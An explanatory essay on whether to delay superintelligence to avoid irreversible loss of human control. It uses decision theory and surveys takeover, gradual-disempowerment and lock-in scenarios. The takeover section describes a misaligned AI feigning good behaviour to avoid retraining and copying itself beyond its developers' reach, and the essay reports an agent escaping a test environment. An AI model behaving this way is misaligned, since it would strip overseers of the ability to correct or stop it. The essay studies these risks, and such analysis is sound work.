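# Irreversible loss of human control versus forgone abundance in arguments about superintelligence

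## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders expect it to bring both great benefits and great danger. The benefits are called abundance, meaning the wealth, medicine and longer life that superintelligence could make possible. The danger is that humans lose control, which here means their collective ability to decide the course of the future and to correct or stop AI systems. Many people argue that we should keep control even if abundance has to wait, because late benefits would still be worth having and lost control may never be regained.

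In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman put this about as strongly as anyone in the industry has. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want every leading lab to commit to the same. In their statement, Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, within limits that would loosen as safety methods improve.

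Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had a different emphasis. It said the upside of artificial general intelligence was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. The two positions are compatible as long as someone can build superintelligence and keep it under control. They conflict if nobody can, and the 2026 statement says which course OpenAI would then take.

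Altman had given the reason a few weeks earlier on a podcast, which TechRadar covered on 5 November in *'We can't get it back'*. People might "intentionally or accidentally" cede the future to systems far more capable than they are, Altman said, "and we can't get it back". He also warned that one person, company or country could become far too powerful. That would also be a loss of human control, because human control is collective. If a single ruler commanded an obedient superintelligence, nearly everyone else would lose their say, even though a human was in control.

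### What abundance would contain

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biologist, tried to describe the benefits of advanced AI concretely. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His central guess is that such a system would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

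Amodei bases that guess on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Small groups of unusually able people tend to make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. More talent should therefore produce more of them, perhaps ten times as many. He doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in a year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

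From this he derives a list of benefits that includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also expects AI to make Alzheimer's disease preventable, though perhaps not to repair the damage in people who already have it. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade. He is less sure of this than of the medical advances, because corruption, law and habit slow an economy in ways that intelligence cannot easily overcome. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will by its nature favour democracy or peace.

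All of these were guesses, as Amodei says, and the medical ones still are. But the predicted date has moved closer. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce powerful AI. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was counting from the present, writing that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". AI can now prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which was one item in his 2024 definition. Landymore (2026) mentions in passing, in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that an AI-written proof resolved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in November.

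### The four premises

Laid out in steps, with the main objection after each premise, the argument runs like this:

1. Loss of human control may be permanent. (Objection: people might win control back, or a well-disposed AI might return it.)
2. People can have most of the postponed abundance later. (Objection: those who die in the meantime cannot.)
3. Waiting teaches people something that makes a later attempt safer. (Objection: the important lessons may come only from building the more capable systems.)
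4. People can in fact wait. (Objection: a rival who does not wait may decide the matter for everyone.)

Therefore people should keep control for now and put off superintelligence.

The "for now" makes this a weaker claim than OpenAI's. In the four premises, the alternative to permanently losing control is a delay, while for Altman and Brockman it is never having superintelligence at all. To prefer "never", one has to think that control is worth more than all the extra abundance, not just ten or twenty years of it.

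Premises 1 and 2 supply the asymmetry. A loss is irreversible here if the people affected could not undo it later by any means available to them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the second premise by calling "now or never" a false dichotomy. They are among the firmest opponents of building superintelligence soon, yet they would think it a great tragedy if humanity never built it. They add that ordinary medical research and narrow AI tools can continue in the meantime. Existing general-purpose AI can also still bring many more benefits. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) argues that if all work on better models had stopped in January 2026, the models of that date would still have gone on changing the world for years, as smartphones did.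 So for as long as they wait, people give up the benefits that superintelligence would add to those from medical research, narrow tools and existing AI.

One objection to delaying superintelligence is that people will die whom it could have saved. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a rogue superintelligence would kill those same people. That is a good reply for anyone who shares their near-certainty that building it soon means death. It is much weaker for someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, because in the other nine cases the delay would have caused those deaths.

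Without premise 3, the asymmetry is no reason to wait. If the gamble will be as dangerous in ten years, waiting only postpones it, though ten more years under human control are worth something. Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have failed this test because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, and studying them for signs of danger would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

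This is one executive's judgement, unsupported by measurement. If a pause in 2023 would have taught little because the models were too weak, someone in 2030 may say the same of a pause in 2026. Amodei's case depends on today's models being similar enough to the dangerous ones for lessons from one to apply to the other. He has some grounds for thinking they are, since recent models have already broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack.

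On premise 4, some labs have already waited. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, "at a real competitive cost", according to the statement that Constantin quotes. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and will in future wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The delays so far have lasted days or weeks, and each company chose its own. They are some evidence that a lab can survive a brief stop, but very little evidence that all labs, in all countries, could stop for a decade. Amodei also warns that simply not building the technology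 could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

### Which outcomes can lead to which

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Control is the power people have over the AI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, lists the two as separate requirements. In the November statement, Altman and Brockman explained why alignment does not guarantee control. Even if the alignment were perfect, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

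An AI could treat people very well and still be impossible to stop. This would be disempowerment, a loss of human control that people may survive, even comfortably. It could happen by accident or through handover, a deliberate transfer of ultimate decision-making power to AI. Some writers in 2026 recommend handover, while others reject it.

| Outcome | Do people have control? | Do they have abundance? | What it can lead on to |
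|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Yes | In part, from existing AI and ordinary science | Any of the other three |
| Superintelligence under human control | Yes | Yes | Disempowerment or extinction, if control slips or people give it away; no superintelligence, if people switch it off |
| Comfortable disempowerment | No | Yes, for as long as the AI provides it | Extinction, if the AI's conduct changes; a return to human control, perhaps, if the AI permits it |
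| Extinction | No | No | Nothing |

The last column contains the core of the argument. People can still reach every other outcome from a world without superintelligence, but they can reach none from extinction. The "perhaps" in the third row is doubtful. If people could reliably get out of disempowerment, premise 1 would apply only to extinction, and the case for waiting would have to rest on the chance that AI kills everyone. The second row is somewhat doubtful too. Nearly everybody wants superintelligence under human control, but people would have to keep that control year after year.

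### Expected value, and who counts

The usual way to weigh a gamble of this kind is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence under human control scores 100, a world that never builds it scores 10, and loss of control scores 0. If building now has an 80% chance of going well, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

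Now suppose people wait ten years and use the time well, so that the chance of success rises to 95%. The good outcome is then worth a little less, say 90, because ten years of benefits have been lost and some people have died without them. Waiting scores 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, which is higher than the score for not waiting.

Waiting comes out only slightly ahead, though, and each premise enters the calculation. The 0 for loss of control assumes that nothing better ever follows (premise 1). The 90 assumes that most of the abundance will still be available after the delay (premise 2). The chance of success rises from 80% to 95% because of what people learn in the meantime (premise 3), and waiting is better only if that chance rises above about 89%. The calculation also assumes that nobody else acts during the ten years (premise 4). If there is a one-in-ten chance that a careless rival ends human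 control in that time, the value of waiting falls to about 77, below that of building now.

In these figures, never building scores 10 and certain loss of control scores 0, so someone with exactly these values would share OpenAI's preference as Altman and Brockman state it. The same person would also build at once, at a 20% risk of losing control for good, if the only alternative were never to build. Loss of control would have to score below −350 for never building to be the better choice. In their sentence, Altman and Brockman rank the outcomes but don't say how much risk of the worst one is acceptable.

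The probabilities also depend on how carefully people build AI. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. The objection is fair, and expected value can account for it, because the 80% and the 95% apply to two different ways of acting.

The 90 is harder to agree on, because it depends on whose lives are counted. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to wait. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist anyway, count. Those who die during a ten-year wait are then a noticeable share of everyone who counts, and the good outcome might be worth 80 after the delay. Waiting then scores 76, which is less than building now. Someone who holds this view may see the choice as a seriously ill patient sees a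 dangerous operation, a comparison the philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn. On an impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people count too. Almost everyone who could ever benefit is then still unborn, so a ten-year delay hardly matters. The 90 becomes something like 99.9, and waiting scores about 95.

Neither view settles how much control itself is worth. A person who cares only about health, wealth and length of life will score comfortable disempowerment near 100, whichever people they count, and will find the 0 in the example absurd. If Altman and Brockman mean their sentence to cover the comfortable case, they must instead rank a long, healthy and prosperous life under an AI that no one can overrule below a world that never gets superintelligence.

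## How human control could be lost, and whether it could be regained

Premise 1 is that people may never recover control once they lose it. How likely that is depends on how they lose it. A misaligned AI could take over suddenly. AI could gradually displace people from the economy, culture and the state. People could deliberately hand over control, or a few of them could use AI to seize power from everyone else.

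*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, people must be able to choose and change their goals, monitor and respond to events, gather enough power to overcome obstacles, and keep their organisations working towards roughly the same ends. People trying to regain control would need the same abilities, possibly while an AI or a ruler worked against them.

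### A sudden takeover by a misaligned AI

In this scenario, developers train a very capable AI whose goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off, so the AI has a reason to seek all three even if it has no ill will towards people. While it is weak, it behaves well because its developers would otherwise retrain it. It copies itself to machines outside their reach and gains access to systems that people depend on. Once it is strong enough to win, it acts faster than people can organise a response.

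Any of these steps could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that each needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could cause serious harm is not evidence that nobody could stop the harm or recover from it. They also deny that every capable AI must seek power.

If the takeover succeeded, people would need a way to stop an AI with copies all over the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. One is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. A single burst produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. A windowless building with metal siding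 would weaken the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike, and the pulse would also wreck the power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI.

Another option, shutting down the internet, would cut off essential services and probably wouldn't work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. The third option, releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, is speculative, and people might lose control of that AI too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The analysis leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might be enough if the AI had not yet spread.

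People would also have to realise what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. An AI that passed for a hostile government could gain time, or start a war between its opponents.

The AI in Vermeer's scenario can survive without human maintainers. This assumption matters because an AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would leave them with leverage over it, even after a severe initial defeat. Once machines could do that work, surviving humans would regain control only if the AI let them or if it failed for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

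### Gradual displacement

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Firms therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideas have needed enough people alive and functioning to pass them on.

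The process begins when AI does some job better or more cheaply than a person. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Schools and employers then invest less in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more certain. As wages shrink, consumers have less money to spend and so less influence over what is produced. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states depend on oil revenue, and have less reason to listen to citizens. They can also use AI to replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order. Meanwhile, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to.

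Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Prosperity in the relative stage can hide the approach of absolute disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so workers might see little reason to protest until late in the process.

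To reverse a gradual loss of control, people would have to use the same powers that the process weakens. A strike does little when AI can do the work, and a boycott does little when consumers account for a small share of spending. Voters could still make the state tax AI profits and share out the money, but the state would then support its citizens instead of depending on them, which would leave them economically stronger but politically weaker. A country that restored human labour by law might also fall behind its rivals. For these reasons Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

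Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios are too smooth, because every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Even an expectation can change events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. Jedlička therefore expects change to branch in different directions, reverse or happen suddenly. OpenAI's public promise to forgo superintelligence if it would mean people losing control is a small example of the kind of reaction these scenarios omit.

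This is a strong objection to any forecast of steady decline, but it is weaker evidence that people could regain control late in the process. Most of the opposition Jedlička describes relies on things people would still have early on, such as jobs that somebody needs them to do and soldiers who might take their side. Once those are gone, a revolt would be much harder to win.

### Voluntary transfer

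A handover might begin with ordinary delegation. Officials notice that an AI makes better decisions about, say, budgets or sentencing, and start to follow its advice routinely. Later they give it formal authority. Finally they make the arrangement binding, perhaps because they fear a future government would undo it.

Only the last step is meant to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating to an AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If they keep all three, the handover is more like a long contract than a loss of control.

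The ability to replace AI with human workers would probably go first, because people who never do a job forget how to do it and their successors never learn. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss of skill and finds that an AI which never fails makes people most vulnerable in the long run, since they get no practice in coping without it. The paper recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI. Its model also implies that removing the AI would restore skills along a different path from the one by which people lost them, a prediction for experiments to test. The paper compares the loss of skill to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over at least 200 million years. This is only an analogy, since people can write down what they know and retrain, while a bacterium has no similar way to recover missing genes.

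People could also keep a formal right to object that has no practical effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls one version of this "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for complaints, gains public trust by appearing to take them seriously, and uses that trust to delegate still more.

Even if people kept their skills and their legal right to take power back, they would still need the AI to comply. An aligned AI would comply, at least if it followed instructions, so voluntary transfer may be the easiest loss of control to reverse. But it is hard to check whether an AI would keep a promise to comply without demanding the power back. People could take some powers back every few years as a test, though an AI that meant to refuse an important demand might comply with all the minor ones. People might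 also never want their power back, and whether that would make a handover acceptable is a moral question.

### Seizure of power by a few people

AI could also let a dictator rule with much less help from other people. Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order or join a coup. Suppose a small group in a government or company gains sole command of the most capable AI. The group could use it for surveillance, hacking and persuasion, and replace unreliable officials with AI systems that obey only its members. The group could then disarm its opponents, including anyone who might build a rival AI. This could happen even if the AI were perfectly aligned with its users.

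To regain control, the excluded majority would need to organise in secret, win over part of the security forces or get help from abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on the government. Machines in the security forces would not defect out of sympathy with a crowd. Foreign help remains possible as long as other countries have comparable AI.

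Still, a human ruler can change their mind, quarrel with allies or die. This is an advantage over rule by a misaligned AI with fixed goals, but a smaller one if the ruler can use AI to prevent these things.

### How lock-in could last

Every regime so far has ended or changed. Its founders died, their successors wanted other things, and its institutions drifted from their original purpose. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could put an end to this pattern. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their argument. Imagine a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could proceed like this:

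1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AI command of the country, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from making robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, reload the original from time to time and have it check that they still serve the same goal.

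No earlier regime could keep its founding goals exactly the same, because judges and party officials reinterpret what they inherit and nobody can bring back the founders to correct them. A computer can compare copies of a file digit by digit and replace a damaged one, so a goal stored this way could stay exactly the same for as long as somebody, or some machine, maintains the hardware.

The essay adds other ways to make power last. Rulers might stop ageing or have themselves copied as software. If Stalin could have copied himself, MacAskill suggests, the copies might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A regime might also design its future citizens to approve of it, so it would hardly need to watch them. Even without world domination, one country could lock in its own constitution, and two could bind each other by an AI-enforced treaty if each could inspect the other's systems.

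A regime also would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which short periods of entrenchment lead to longer ones. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to develop what it needs to survive the next hundred.

Competition could upset such plans, because a power that fixes its values forever may lose to a rival that adapts. The Forethought essay replies that a dominant power would have no such rivals, and that several fixed regimes could coexist if defence became much easier than attack. A regime can also fix its goals but stay flexible about how to pursue them. But nobody knows whether one power will dominate, or whether defence will have the advantage.

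Drift is harder to rule out than the copying argument suggests. Perfect copies preserve an AI's weights, but they do not determine how an old constitution applies to a case its drafters never imagined. Reloading the original AI may not help, since the case would be new to it too. The scheme also assumes in step 1 that people know how to give an AI a precise goal and make it last. Anyone who expects a takeover because alignment is so difficult has reason to doubt that assumption. A misaligned AI might also struggle to pass its goals on to its successors.

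Outside shocks, such as natural disasters and unexpected inventions, could also threaten a regime. Widely scattered backups protect against many disasters. The regime would also have to survive new inventions until they stopped causing upheavals. MacAskill argues that this would eventually happen, because a sufficiently advanced society would have discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

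The case for lock-in is thus theoretical, as its supporters acknowledge. Holden Karnofsky argues in his "most important century" essays that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his discussion of the idea is "pretty hand-wavy" and isn't backed by an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which came later, gives a much fuller argument, but nobody has yet observed such a society. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be.

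However, these objections bear more on whether one set of rulers or values could last than on whether people would regain control. If an AI's goals drifted over a thousand years, people would live under whatever goals it had by then. If a rival AI overthrew it, an AI would still be in control. People could benefit from a regime's fall only if they had enough power to replace it. A human might well inherit power after a human tyranny, but that seems much less likely after a long period of AI rule.

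### Degrees of control and unnoticed thresholds

Most losses of control would be partial. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, and that one group can lose control while another gains it. When an agent escaped from OpenAI's test environment in September, the company lost control of the agent but could still pause its own testing and training.

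*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks scenarios by how much damage they do and how hard the damage is to stop. "Deviation" covers minor harms that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is very destructive, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Only "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent. Stix and colleagues also found that official definitions disagree. The International AI Safety Report takes loss of control to mean that people have no clear path to regaining it, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply this. The ranking leaves out disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so it does not help assess a permanent loss of control in which people live comfortably.

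If control comes in degrees, its loss may become irreversible without anybody noticing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may go undetected until people have already ceded their authority. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which ordinary institutions can no longer rebuild lost human abilities. A government can still retrain its staff before that point, but afterwards retraining would take such a large and lasting investment that no institution would see a reason to pay for it when AI already does the work well.

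This threshold comes too early to mark a strictly irreversible loss of control, because a society that refuses to pay for retraining could still change its mind. But if it keeps refusing while its citizens lose income and political influence, they may eventually become unable to pay, and no election or battle need mark the change.

Better measurement might give some warning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. None of these figures would show where the threshold lies. *Policy myopia* leaves that as an open research question and predicts that the threshold will move as AI improves and institutions delegate more. The surest test is to try taking control back, which is a reason to try early and often, while a failed attempt would still do little harm.

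The possibility of an unnoticed threshold strengthens the case for caution, since people can't plan to stop just short of a line they can't see. But claims about hidden thresholds are hard to refute, because no current measurement would disprove that the point of no return is close or already behind us. They therefore deserve less weight than claims about specific powers that people have lost and failed to recover.

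### What waiting could lose for good

Premise 2, that most of the abundance can wait, is roughly true for humanity as a whole but false for the people who die before it arrives. About 60 million people die each year, and their deaths are fully irreversible by the test applied to loss of control.

A pause could also become a permanent ban. A ban is more reversible than most losses of control, because later governments can repeal it as long as people remain in control. But they may never do so, since officials and companies come to depend on the rules, experts retire, and the public gets used to thinking of the technology as too dangerous to develop. A ban enforced by AI would be harder to reverse. The binding treaty in the Forethought essay could forbid superintelligence instead of protecting a border. If it could never lapse, the signatories would have permanently ruled out superintelligence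 and given up some human control in the process.

Civilisation might also collapse before superintelligence arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, even one quite unlike today's. A recoverable collapse would kill many people and perhaps delay abundance by centuries, but people could still reach it afterwards. The risk of an unrecoverable collapse during a wait depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. At a rate of one in a thousand, the risk over ten years would be about 1%. Building superintelligence sooner would remove this risk only if it made war, pandemics and other causes of collapse less likely, and it might make them more likely for a while.

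Finally, the possibility that a permanent human tyranny might take hold during the wait is a weaker argument against waiting than it looks, because without very advanced AI, tyrants still grow old and need human helpers. A worldwide pause would keep everyone from getting the tools that might let a tyrant rule indefinitely. The danger is greater if only some countries respect the pause, or if AI well short of superintelligence is enough to automate a police state. In either case, the same seizure of power is also one of the dangers of building AI, so it cannot count only against delay.

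Deaths are the only loss from waiting that is certain to happen and to be permanent, though the number that superintelligence would have prevented is unknown. Humans might never lose control, and in most of the ways they could lose it, they might regain it. A permanent loss of control would affect everyone alive and everyone born afterwards.

| Loss | How permanent is it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Completely | Nobody is left to recover |
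| Sudden takeover that people survive | Probably permanent once AI needs no human upkeep | No known way of stopping a globally spread AI is likely to be reliable |
| Gradual displacement | Reversible early, perhaps not late | People lose the income and influence they would need to reverse it |
| Voluntary transfer | Reversible while people keep the skills to govern and the AI gives power back | Skills fade with disuse, and a promise to return power is hard to test |
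| Seizure of power by a few people | Long-lasting, possibly indefinite | AI replaces the helpers who could have defected, and may free rulers from ageing |
| Deaths during a delay | Completely, for those who die | Later cures cannot help them |
| A pause that becomes a ban | Reversible in principle | Governments can repeal it, unless they have had AI make it binding |
| Collapse before superintelligence | Depends on whether civilisation can recover | Survivors may rebuild, or may lose the capacity to do so |
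| Human tyranny that begins during a delay | Usually temporary, possibly indefinite with advanced AI | Rulers die and helpers defect, unless AI removes both limits |

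## Why waiting has value when a choice cannot be undone

Waiting could be better than building superintelligence now, even if building it now is expected to do more good than harm. Waiting has value when a choice is permanent and people expect to know more about it later. Economists developed this idea in the 1970s while studying decisions about wild land, and have since applied it to factories and AI.

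### Wild land and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much it will bring in, or how much people will come to value the land in its natural state, but both will become clearer with time. A planner who waits can use that later knowledge to decide whether to develop the land, while a planner who develops it today will learn the same things too late to change the decision.

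Economists used to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and then choose the option with the higher total. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having done the same. This method leaves out the planner's ability to change course. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who use averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected value. The correction, called the irreversibility effect, is that people who expect to learn more should be slower to do something permanent.

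Arrow and Fisher called the value that the averages leave out quasi-option value. It is the extra worth of a choice that leaves room to act on what one learns later. In the land example it has the form

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for expected value. A planner who learns the truth before choosing gets the better use of the land in every case, which gives the amount to the left of the minus sign. A planner who has to choose first gets only the use that is better on average, which gives the amount to the right. The difference is never negative, since a planner who learns something can always ignore it.

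Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply the same idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their simplest example, a firm can pay for a factory that will make one widget a year forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall next year and then stay fixed. By the usual rule, the firm should build if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. But a firm that waits a year will see the new price first and can avoid building a factory that loses money. Its position is like owning a call option, which is a right but not a duty to buy a share at a fixed price, and building uses up the option. Fisher showed that this model and the land model are mathematically equivalent. Pindyck had pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that this situation is common in business, since firms cannot get most of their investment spending back but can delay it.

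### A worked example

Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of going well, an outcome worth 100, and a 10% chance of ruin, worth −100. Never building it is worth 0. People can also wait and run a test that reveals whether building it would go well or end in ruin. The delay lowers the value of a good outcome from 100 to 95. If the test shows that building would end in ruin, they don't build.

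| Choice | Value in the good case (90%) | Value in the ruinous case (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −100 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 95 | −100 | 75.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 95 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning raises the value of waiting from 75.5 to 85.5, so the quasi-option value is 10. Delay lowers the expected value by 4.5, because there is a 90% chance of losing 5. Waiting is therefore worth 5.5 more than building now. It would be worth even more if people who discovered a danger could also remove it. For example, if a repaired superintelligence were worth 90, waiting would be worth 94.5.

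The 10 and the 5.5 are easy to confuse. Quasi-option value can't be negative, but the net advantage of waiting can be, if the losses from delay are large enough. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the economist A. Myrick Freeman had confused the two when he concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Arrow and Fisher had said from the start that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

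Some people who reason this way about AI seem less willing to consider what keeping options open would require giving up. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call the case for "radical efforts to maximize optionality" overwhelmingly strong for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible. They are writing about governments' ability to respond to AI, and they may be right that it is very valuable. But Arrow and Fisher's model does not favour keeping options open regardless of the sacrifice. In the example above, an option that cost 12 to keep would not be worth keeping.

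The example assumes a perfect test. To see how good the test has to be, let *p* be the chance of ruin, *L* the loss it would bring, *G* the gain from success, *c* the cost of delay in the good case, and *s* the share of ruinous cases that the test catches. The two choices are then worth:

- Build now: (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*
- Wait: (1 − *p*)(*G* − *c*) − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

Subtract one from the other, and waiting turns out to be better when

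*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Waiting for the test is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin, times the share of ruinous cases the test detects (*s*), times the loss from ruin, exceeds the chance of success times the loss from delay. With the numbers above, 0.1 × *s* × 100 must exceed 0.9 × 5, so the test must catch more than 45% of ruinous cases.

*G*, the size of the gain, has dropped out of the comparison, so expecting great abundance is not by itself a reason to hurry. The size of the gain matters only if it affects how much is lost by waiting. That loss, *c*, may well be larger when the gain is larger. If each year of waiting loses a fixed percentage of the gain, for example, *c* rises with *G*.

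The rule leaves out false alarms. If the test sometimes wrongly flags a good superintelligence as ruinous, and people then never build it, they lose nearly everything they hoped for. Even if the test catches every ruinous case, building now would be better unless false alarms occur in fewer than about 6.4% of good cases. False alarms matter much less if people respond to them by testing again.

The rule also compares waiting only with building now, not with never building, which scores 0. If ruin were ten times worse, at −1,000, building now would score −10. A test that caught 5% of ruinous cases would satisfy the rule, but waiting and then building would still score −9.5. Planning to build after the test is better than never building only if the test catches more than 14.5% of ruinous cases.

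Waiting can be worthwhile once without being worthwhile forever. Suppose that a round of testing costs 5 and catches half of ruinous cases. The first round is just worth it, because it averts an expected loss of 5 at an expected cost of 4.5. If it finds nothing, the chance of ruin falls to about 5.3%. A second, identical round would avert an expected loss of only 2.6 at an expected cost of 4.7, so building would then be the better choice.

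### When waiting is worth less

All of the quasi-option value in the example comes from the test. If *s* is zero, waiting loses 4.5 and brings no benefit. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value likewise lists an opportunity to learn more as one of three ingredients, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. People who argue for delaying superintelligence often emphasize uncertainty and irreversibility, but say much less about who would learn what during the delay.

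The irreversibility effect is also less dependable when people choose how much to do, not just whether to do it. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. That prospect also encourages caution in Epstein's example of a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. But it can lead a household to save less. Suppose a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Because they can't recover money they have spent, they have a reason to spend less at first and keep more to invest once they know the return. But better information will also help them invest more wisely, which makes them better off in future and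 lets them afford more spending today.

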